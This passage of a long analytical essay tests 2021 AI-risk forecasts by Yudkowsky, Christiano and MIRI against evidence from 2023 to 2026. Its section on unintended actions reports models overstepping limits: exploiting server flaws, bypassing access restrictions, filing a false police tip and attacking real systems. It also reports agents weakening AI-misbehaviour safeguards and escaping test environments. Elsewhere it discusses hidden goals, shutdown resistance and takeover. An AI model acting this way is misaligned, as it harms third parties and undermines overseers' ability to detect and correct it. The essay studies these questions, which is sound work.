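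METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the combined effect at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. They also tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate ($1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$), close to the doubling Christiano had in mind.

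The estimate depends heavily on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. It did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence from the published version. Still, it supports the first half of Christiano's forecast, since AI came close to doubling the pace of research at a leading company and no catastrophe happened first.

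### Alignment research in particular

The second half of that forecast is harder to check, because nobody has measured how much AI has sped up alignment research as a whole. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026. That figure doesn't show how much AI sped up the work, because it is a rough count of where researchers directed their effort, and OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

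AI has made at least one measured contribution to alignment research. In a survey of earlier work, Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment by Wen and others in which a team of agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Alignment researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The agents did better than human researchers in a limited comparison. Christiano predicted this sort of help, though the agents received an automatic score showing whether each attempt had worked.

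Much of alignment research has no such score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could at least recognize a promising research proposal. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them, discuss disagreements with a partner and rate them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

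Coin tosses would score 50% on average and would do as well as Fable 5 about once in 25 attempts. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. They think future models could close the gap with people.

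The human results are also a problem for Christiano's optimism. He had argued that in almost every field, verifying a good idea is much easier than coming up with one. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Judging a proposal means guessing how a project will turn out, so people may be much better at judging finished work. But if experts often can't agree on which alignment project is worth doing, they will have trouble checking an AI that chooses projects for them.

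Yudkowsky's warning has not come true so far either. Models now write AI code daily and have helped with some alignment research, and no disaster has resulted. He could reply that these tasks are only parts of the work, and that he was talking about an AI that solves alignment. That is a fair reading of what he told Ngo, but it allows for a long period in which AI helps with the work and people remain in charge.

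### Unintended actions in the real world

Language models also had many small failures in these years. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, an account of actions Claude took on real websites during tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access restriction and got around limits on a tool it used to read web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little harm.

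Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic more than two months later (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic said it was changing its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

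Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise finish a task. This is a mild version of what Soares predicted when he compared a workable plan to a laser that refocuses in fog. In the case of the police tip, Claude followed a vague instruction when a sensible person would have stopped. That fits Soares's prediction less well, because Claude was not overcoming an obstacle.

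Anthropic considered some incidents it had disclosed earlier to be much more serious. In cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, Claude was told to attack a simulated target with no internet connection, but a setup error had connected the test environment to the real internet. Several models then attacked real organizations' systems. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for such cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

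The faulty setup explains much of the behavior, but not all of it. Anthropic later altered the record of one incident to give the model better reason to think its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, even though it recognized that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic called the behavior misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise, never hid what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic thought such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also published the transcript for others to study.

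EconoTimes reported that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. It also reported that California was suing the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. Weakening a safeguard is more worrying than sending a false tip, because people rely on safeguards to detect other misbehavior.

These incidents show that the useful models of 2026 are less passively safe than GPT-3 was, though none resembles an attempt to take over. Anthropic's released models have protections against misuse for hacking, which would be unnecessary if the models were bad at it. A model that can write and repair complicated software can apparently also break into it, much as Yudkowsky's red-car driver can drive blue cars. This supports the generalization claim only modestly, because outsiders can't tell how much of the skill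 came from general programming and how much from practice on security problems.

### What several years without a catastrophe favor

Ngo and Christiano's picture has held up well for the early period. AI became valuable to researchers, and even sped up AI research, while it was still too weak to cause the disaster Yudkowsky feared. METR's external *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports this. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe.

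But no company has used these systems to stop others from building stronger ones, which was the subject of the pivotal-act claim. So far, the systems have mostly helped developers build stronger ones. An agent that does a day's work for an AI researcher brings the next model closer, and rivals have agents too. If this continues, careless groups will catch up with the leader sooner, leaving less time for anyone to stop them.

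The clearest sign that usefulness has not brought control is that OpenAI, which had some of the strongest AI in the world, asked its rivals to slow down because it had no means of making them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that faster progress was creating new dangers. He asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

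His appeal also slightly supports Christiano's view that experience with AI would help convince people of the danger. Yudkowsky could reply that a warning won't save anyone unless the companies act on it.

### Why weaker systems cannot settle it

Several years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about what a much stronger AI would do, because MIRI and Christiano both mostly expected those years to be uneventful. Suppose MIRI's view implied a 95% chance of reaching the end of 2026 without an AI catastrophe, and Christiano's implied 99.9%. Someone who initially gave the two views equal odds should now favor Christiano's by about 51 to 49. These probabilities are invented, but any others this high and this close together would give a similar result.

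Usefulness could be stronger evidence. If it was twice as likely under Christiano's view as under MIRI's that AI would nearly double the pace of research before any catastrophe, someone who started at even odds between the two views should now favor Christiano's by two to one. Nobody recorded such probabilities in 2021, so people have to reconstruct them from remarks in a chat, and each side can choose estimates that favor its own view.

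The behavior of current models is also limited evidence about stronger ones, which would have different options. A model that could not win a conflict with its operators has little to gain from starting one, whatever its goals. Testing a model teaches developers something about a slightly stronger one and much less about a far stronger one. Christiano would say that developers increase capabilities gradually and can test again at each step. Yudkowsky and Soares expected a jump, after which the earlier tests would be of little use. How much people can learn from weaker models therefore depends on how quickly capabilities grow, which is also in dispute.

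Critics find this reply too convenient because it allows a pessimist to dismiss every harmless system as too weak to count, and the first system that did count might kill everyone before the argument could be settled. Ngo made a similar complaint in 2021, when he said that the pivotal-act framing assumed disaster unless an optimist could show otherwise. The list of dangerous abilities also seems to shrink as models acquire them. Yudkowsky once gave the need to write AI code as a reason why alignment research was so dangerous. If he now says that models don't write it well enough for that to matter, he should explain how well they would have to write it.

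He and Soares did not invent the reply after the fact, since Soares had already said much the same about GPT-3 in September 2021. The critics' complaint is strongest against a pessimist who won't say what signs would come before a dangerous system.

One remedy is to choose the warning signs beforehand. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, and METR thought that the company's July models had plausibly crossed it, though METR considered those models unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Crossing such a threshold doesn't prove that the next system will be dangerous, but setting it in advance makes it harder to move later.

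Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a much darker conclusion from METR's findings on Anthropic. He wrote that AI would fully drive its own improvement in less than a year on a naive extrapolation, and that if this happened so soon, it would probably kill everyone. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit an obstacle, though METR had found no obvious one. If he is right about the timing, developers will have only months to learn from systems slightly weaker than the ones MIRI feared, and Christiano's gradual inspections will have to happen very fast.

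## What MIRI said and did about language models after 2022

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it changed some minds at MIRI about the route claim. In episode *#368* of the Lex Fridman Podcast that month, Yudkowsky said GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get, and that he was a bit worried about the next model. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and that these staff now found it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms.

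In 2021 Yudkowsky expected AGI to need at least one more big insight, so this is a real change. But it made the staff more pessimistic, because a shorter route leaves less time to solve alignment. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, the median estimate for AGI's arrival was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person expected it to take 52 years.

### Why text prediction need not stop at human ability

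That April, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* against the idea that a model trained on human writing must level off at human intelligence. In his example, a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reads the product first, so to predict the primes it would have to factor a huge number, which is extremely hard. A model that guesses the digits of a 100-digit prime at random has a loss of about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ per digit, or 230 in total, while a model that could factor the product would have almost none.

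Yudkowsky argued that training keeps rewarding improvement long after a model can write as well as a person, though he did not expect GPTs to factor large numbers. The internet text that a model is trained to predict includes experimental results that even the scientists could not have guessed beforehand, and essays that took someone days to write. He concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

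*AGI Ruin* had already argued that a powerful text predictor would not think like a person, but the point that predicting human text has no ceiling at human intelligence was mostly new. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks human data caps an AI at human level. It is less informative about what real networks will learn, since a loss can reward an ability that no network ever acquires. One critic in the comments disputed Yudkowsky's claim that GPT's task is harder than being a human, arguing that being a human has no ceiling at human intelligence either, because smarter people are better at it. The critic added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, since developers had stopped training their models on human text alone.

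The same month, Bensinger published a summary of the basic case for expecting disaster from AI. He allowed that GPT-4 might already be an AGI by some definitions, so he set the threshold at AI that can do science and engineering in general. For example, he did not expect AI to perform open-heart surgery in an ordinary operating room, or to match a smart human across all the work of a hard science, before it reached that threshold. He was not sure GPT-like systems would get that far. If they did, he expected their internal workings to be alien, because a program can model people without resembling them, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. The summary mostly restated MIRI's position, but Bensinger also wrote that he would be outright optimistic if he learned that AGI was 200 years away, which explains why faster progress made him more pessimistic.

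### Barnett's argument

GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions, so some people thought MIRI should become more hopeful. The most careful version of this argument came from Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguished three things an AI might do with human values:

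- It might understand them. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to fail at this.
- It might provide an explicit function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is. MIRI called the problem of getting such a function value identification.
- It might care about them, meaning that it acts to bring good outcomes about.

Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving value identification, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Understanding human values is not enough to solve this problem, since an AI that understands them could lie about them or say nothing. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, but he argued that MIRI had thought both identifying them and getting an AI to care about them were hard, that the first now looked much easier, and that MIRI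 should therefore be somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

### What the older texts support

Barnett had good evidence that MIRI once considered value identification hard. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the center of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should get out unhurt. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the *Fantasia* scene in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for an AI to learn values and making sure the AI pursued what it had learned.

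MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, supports MIRI's side. In it, MIRI warned that an AI smart enough to work out its makers' intentions would not necessarily act on them, just as people know why evolution made sex pleasant and use contraceptives anyway. MIRI considered it implausible that anyone could write out human intentions by hand, but suggested that an AI might learn values from examples, as programs learn to recognize cats. GPT-4 learned what people value in roughly this way.

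Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that MIRI is "always in every instance" talking about an AI's preferences and not its predictions. That claim is too strong, because Soares's talk treated learning the right values and pursuing them as separate tasks. Bensinger gave a better defense in the discussion under Barnett's post. He said the cauldron story illustrated how hard it is to define even a small task so that an AI pursuing it to the limit does no serious damage, and had nothing to do with the broom misunderstanding English. That reading fits the talk, though it still makes specifying the goal part of the difficulty.

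Some other critics of MIRI went further than Barnett and said Yudkowsky had expected AIs to understand human concepts only just before superintelligence, or after it. Barnett found some support for this in a comment from 2010, in which Yudkowsky answered "Well said" to someone who had written that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched humans at science, and he called this an update to some of their models. But he denied that Yudkowsky would have considered early language ability a solution to a major part of alignment.

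### Making an AI care

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but they shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about it. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it made the right preferences a smaller target to hit.

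A commenter suggested that GPT-4 had made the target easy to describe, since a programmer could now write a line of code that asks GPT what is good. Bensinger answered that a line of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody thinks this helps with alignment. Other commenters objected that a person on the phone is slower than the AI and knows little about its situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. This objection to the analogy is fair, but it leaves open how to make the rest of the AI act on the answer.

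Another commenter gave a more precise reason why better understanding might not help. Suppose training favors simple goals, so that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability. If the intended goal takes 30 bits and an unwanted one takes 20, the unwanted goal is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. A model that understands the world better might need only 15 bits and 5, but the unwanted goal would still be 1,024 times as likely. Understanding helps only if it shortens the intended goal's description by more than the unwanted one's. Nobody had measured such lengths in a real network, so the example mainly shows what Barnett and MIRI would need to find out.

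Soares thought that choosing something worth optimizing for was less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the rest was aiming a powerful AI at anything at all. He also recalled telling people from OpenAI, or perhaps Anthropic, in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. That counts in his favor, but GPT-3 had been out for more than a year by then, and Barnett was asking about a change of mind since about 2007, so Soares could have been surprised earlier.

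Bensinger restated an argument from *AGI Ruin*, that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad preferences. Suppose an AI's developers want it to make diamonds, and it comes to want digits of pi instead. If it believes that making diamonds for now is the best way to get its digits, it will do as well in training as an AI that really wants diamonds.

A commenter replied that developers choose what to reward, so they can penalize bad preferences as heavily as false beliefs. Training can also become more detailed as a model improves. For example, a model that learns never to lie can later learn that it may lie to protect someone from Nazis. This works when bad preferences produce bad behavior that the developers notice. In Bensinger's example, they produce no such behavior. Højmark later found a milder version of the problem in an experiment on o3, since a model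 that follows its grader looks honest as long as the grader rewards honesty.

Yudkowsky called the success of deep learning in general a "huge update against alignment success", because nobody can see how such networks work. He said it would be a "small update in favor" if language models ended up at the center of advanced AI, because people might find a way to make readable sentences an essential part of the AI's thinking. He placed little hope in the models' knowledge of ordinary morality. He wanted an AI to value things like corrigibility and having little impact on the world, and he said human text lacks these values because humans don't hold them. A commenter answered that people write about those ideas too. OpenAI's later success in making a model more open to correction in conversation suggests that training can make some use of what people have written.

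Barnett, who demanded an update in response to GPT-4, and Yudkowsky, who said it should hardly change anyone's outlook, could both be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone in 2017 saw a 50% chance of specifying the right values and, independently, a 2% chance of making an AI care about them. They would have put the overall chance of success at 1%. If GPT-4 then convinced them that the first problem was solved, their estimate would double, but only to 2%.

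The bigger disagreement is therefore about the 2%. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett granted that GPT-4 might only be imitating ethical behavior, but thought it more plausible that its good behavior was real and would carry over to new situations. One reader who sided with MIRI thought current models cared about people's preferences to some degree, and that the hard part was getting powerful AIs to do so robustly. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make, without separate filters, a language model that nobody could trick into misbehaving.

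### Long tasks and wanting

In November 2023, Soares replied to people who asked when MIRI would admit that language models had turned out not to want much. He wrote in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) that the models were also bad at long projects, such as large feats of engineering, and that the two facts were more or less the same. Things keep going wrong in a long project, and succeeding means returning to the same target after each setback.

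He called this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and made no claim about feelings. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might start to say it does if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. He had made the same argument about lasers in 2021, but now explained more clearly why harmless chatbots had not changed his mind. He added that the AI's target might not be the one its developers trained it on, and he again expected such an AI to resist being shut down.

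Part of this is true almost by definition. If wanting an outcome means reaching it despite many obstacles, then an AI that reliably finishes long projects wants to finish them. Later models have developed as Soares expected. Agents now complete tasks that take a person most of a day, and Anthropic has caught Claude working around restrictions to complete its tasks. But it doesn't follow from this definition that an AI's goal differs from the intended one, or that it would resist shutdown.

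A later review of Soares's post listed several ways such an AI might still be safe, none of which the post discussed. The AI might want both to finish its project and to act with integrity, as many people do, and integrity might take priority when the two conflict. Developers might find a way to make it want to finish the project without that desire ever making betrayal look attractive. Or people could keep humans involved and not build AIs that carry out long projects alone, though there is a lot of money in building them.

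### The turn to policy

MIRI began to cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, well before ChatGPT, according to its end-of-year update (2024). Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI started in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI turned to policy in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, explained the change in the *Mission and Strategy Update* in January 2024. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. If they wouldn't agree yet, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

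| What changed | Kind of change | MIRI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AGI may need few or no new algorithms | Belief, among some of the staff | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than they expected |
| Alignment research is even less likely to succeed in time | Belief | Too little progress, at MIRI and elsewhere |
| Governments might act | Belief | ChatGPT seems to have widened the debate, and the public took warnings seriously |
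| Less alignment research at MIRI | Strategy | Its leaders lost hope in their main research program |
| Policy and public communication come first | Strategy | Less hope for a technical solution and more for a political one |

MIRI thus attributes two of these changes at least partly to language models. The models made the technical problem more urgent, but they also made politicians easier to talk to. Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon wrote that MIRI wouldn't have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

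MIRI's turn to policy is the biggest change to the pivotal-act argument. In 2021 that argument assumed that people could not stop careless developers without a powerful AI. When Ngo asked about deep cooperation between the US and China, Yudkowsky said he was skeptical of political outcomes better than any in history. Two years later, in *Time*, he called for a worldwide ban on large new training runs, enforced by treaty. MIRI acknowledged that until recently it had put much more hope in solutions that used aligned AI. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Ngo had expected useful AI to make people take AGI more seriously, and events supported that prediction. This doesn't refute the claim that no weak AI could stop a dangerous one, because ChatGPT only alarmed people, who would still have to stop the dangerous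 AI themselves.

In a note dissenting from MIRI's new plan, staff member Lisa Thiergart wrote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that it should hire more people for experiments. She thought technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public, and she doubted that much regulation would come within three years. Yudkowsky and Soares went further than the institute. They thought people at their current level of intelligence should not try to align AI at all, and should first find ways to make humans smarter.

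The new strategy soon became MIRI's main public message. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* described growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively greater hope for international agreements. By December, MIRI thought an extinction-scale catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI.

### The 2025 book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book says the most fundamental fact about current AIs is that they are "grown, not crafted". It compares AI engineers to biologists who can read an organism's DNA without knowing how the adult will behave. One of its examples is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users. Yudkowsky had made the same argument about GPT-3 in *AGI Ruin*, but he and Soares could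 now illustrate it with products millions of people had heard of.

Sydney is good evidence that a company can release a model without knowing how it will behave. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, because a chatbot trained on fiction can produce threats without planning to carry them out.

*Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page in the book's online supplement, says "It isn't clear". It notes that people used to say language models could think only in a single pass, but that researchers have since got them to write and review long chains of reasoning. Yudkowsky had relied on a similar limitation in 2021, when he said that nobody could make GPT-3 more dangerous by turning up a dial. So by 2025 the position had moved from "probably not" to uncertainty. The page also says that the book isn't a warning about language models in particular and that another approach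 might reach superintelligence even if they do not, so MIRI's case for stopping no longer depends on whether language models can get there.

### Whether anything could count against the view

Ngo had raised an early form of this complaint on September 14, 2021. In the second log of his discussion with Yudkowsky, he said Yudkowsky had put too much trust in one powerful abstraction, self-improvement, and might be doing the same with consequentialism. He said such abstractions become messier in the real world, which predictably makes them less applicable.

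Yudkowsky answered that a good abstraction still applies, with some mess around it. He compared his mistake to that of a company that worries about how to serve a million users but fails before then because it can't hire enough programmers. He also worried that people would hear his theory as an explanation that fits any outcome, like blaming capitalism for everything. When Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were evidence for his theory of utility, Yudkowsky said the Apollo program was much deeper evidence. But everyone already knew about the Moon landings, so this was not the advance prediction Ngo wanted.

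MIRI later answered that the outcome of AI development is easier to predict than the path to it. Yudkowsky gave Barnett this as the reason nobody at MIRI had expected GPT-4. Such a position can be reasonable. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can predict the loss without predicting a single move. But the beginner knows how such games usually end, and nobody has seen a conflict between people and a superintelligence. In a review of the 2025 book, *Lawfare* called its central thesis unproven. The review said the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. It suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares may not be able to settle these questions.

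A commenter on Soares's post about long tasks made this criticism more pointedly, suspecting that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times as fast. Soares had not said how long a project an AI must finish before its wants, or lack of them, would be informative.

The charge is too broad if it covers everything MIRI believes. The route claim could be proved wrong, and some of MIRI's staff revised it when GPT-4 came out. Bensinger is also consistent about timing. Fast AI progress makes him more worried, so slow progress should make him less worried, and he said it would. He also said it would be good news if there were a specific way to use language models' command of language to solve part of alignment.

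One critic suggested making AIs reason in text that people can read, and Bensinger replied that MIRI had already tried to support such work with its Visible Thoughts Project. Companies have since built reasoning models that write out their thoughts. By Yudkowsky's own account, this should count as a small reason for hope, as long as the models can't do their real reasoning outside that text.

The alignment-difficulty claim is much harder to refute, because it concerns a system that does not exist yet. The terms "small" and "huge" are also vague enough to fit almost any result. MIRI could make the claim more testable by saying which results on present models would lower its estimate and by how much.

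### Looking back on Yudkowsky and Christiano

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, reviewed Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* for an annual retrospective on posts from 2022. Kosoy was closer to Yudkowsky on most technical questions but agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky is often overconfident. An old example is his prediction that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. Kosoy traced many of the two men's disagreements to their different views on whether AI progress will be smooth.

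In the review, Kosoy granted that the success of language models partly vindicated Christiano's hope of building AI by imitating people, but she expected imitation to be inefficient. A user who wants a correct answer doesn't care whether the model spells "color" the American or the British way, yet the training loss penalizes a wrong guess about spelling just as it does a wrong guess about a fact. Reinforcement learning can focus the model on what matters, but then the model is no longer simply imitating a person and may lose any safety that came from imitation.

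Kosoy also described how smooth progress could end in a sudden takeoff. Christiano had sometimes modeled AI progress with a curve whose growth rate is proportional to the square of its level, so that it rises smoothly and reaches infinity on a definite date. Kosoy proposed two such curves, one for ordinary AI research and one for AI designed to improve itself, with the world following whichever is higher. Take these invented examples, where $t$ is in years:

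$$x_1 = \frac{20}{20-t}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{2}{10-t}.$$

The self-improvement curve $x_2$ starts at a fifth of $x_1$ and stays below it for almost nine years. When $x_2$ overtakes $x_1$, progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast without a jump in the level of AI, which would then reach infinity in about 1.1 years instead of 11. Someone who watched only the leading curve would have seen no warning. So the smooth progress of language models is weaker evidence against the speed claim than it seems, although nobody has shown that a second curve like this exists.

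Kosoy had grouped Yudkowsky with researchers who hope to solve alignment in theory before dangerous systems arrive. Yudkowsky rejected that description because he did not think people could solve the problem on paper, or by adjusting passively safe systems and hoping their good behavior would last as they became dangerous. His message to humanity was to "back off and augment". When someone asked how smarter humans would solve alignment, he said they could do it however they liked. This leaves the hardest part of the plan to people who do not exist yet, and one reader found the answer coy.
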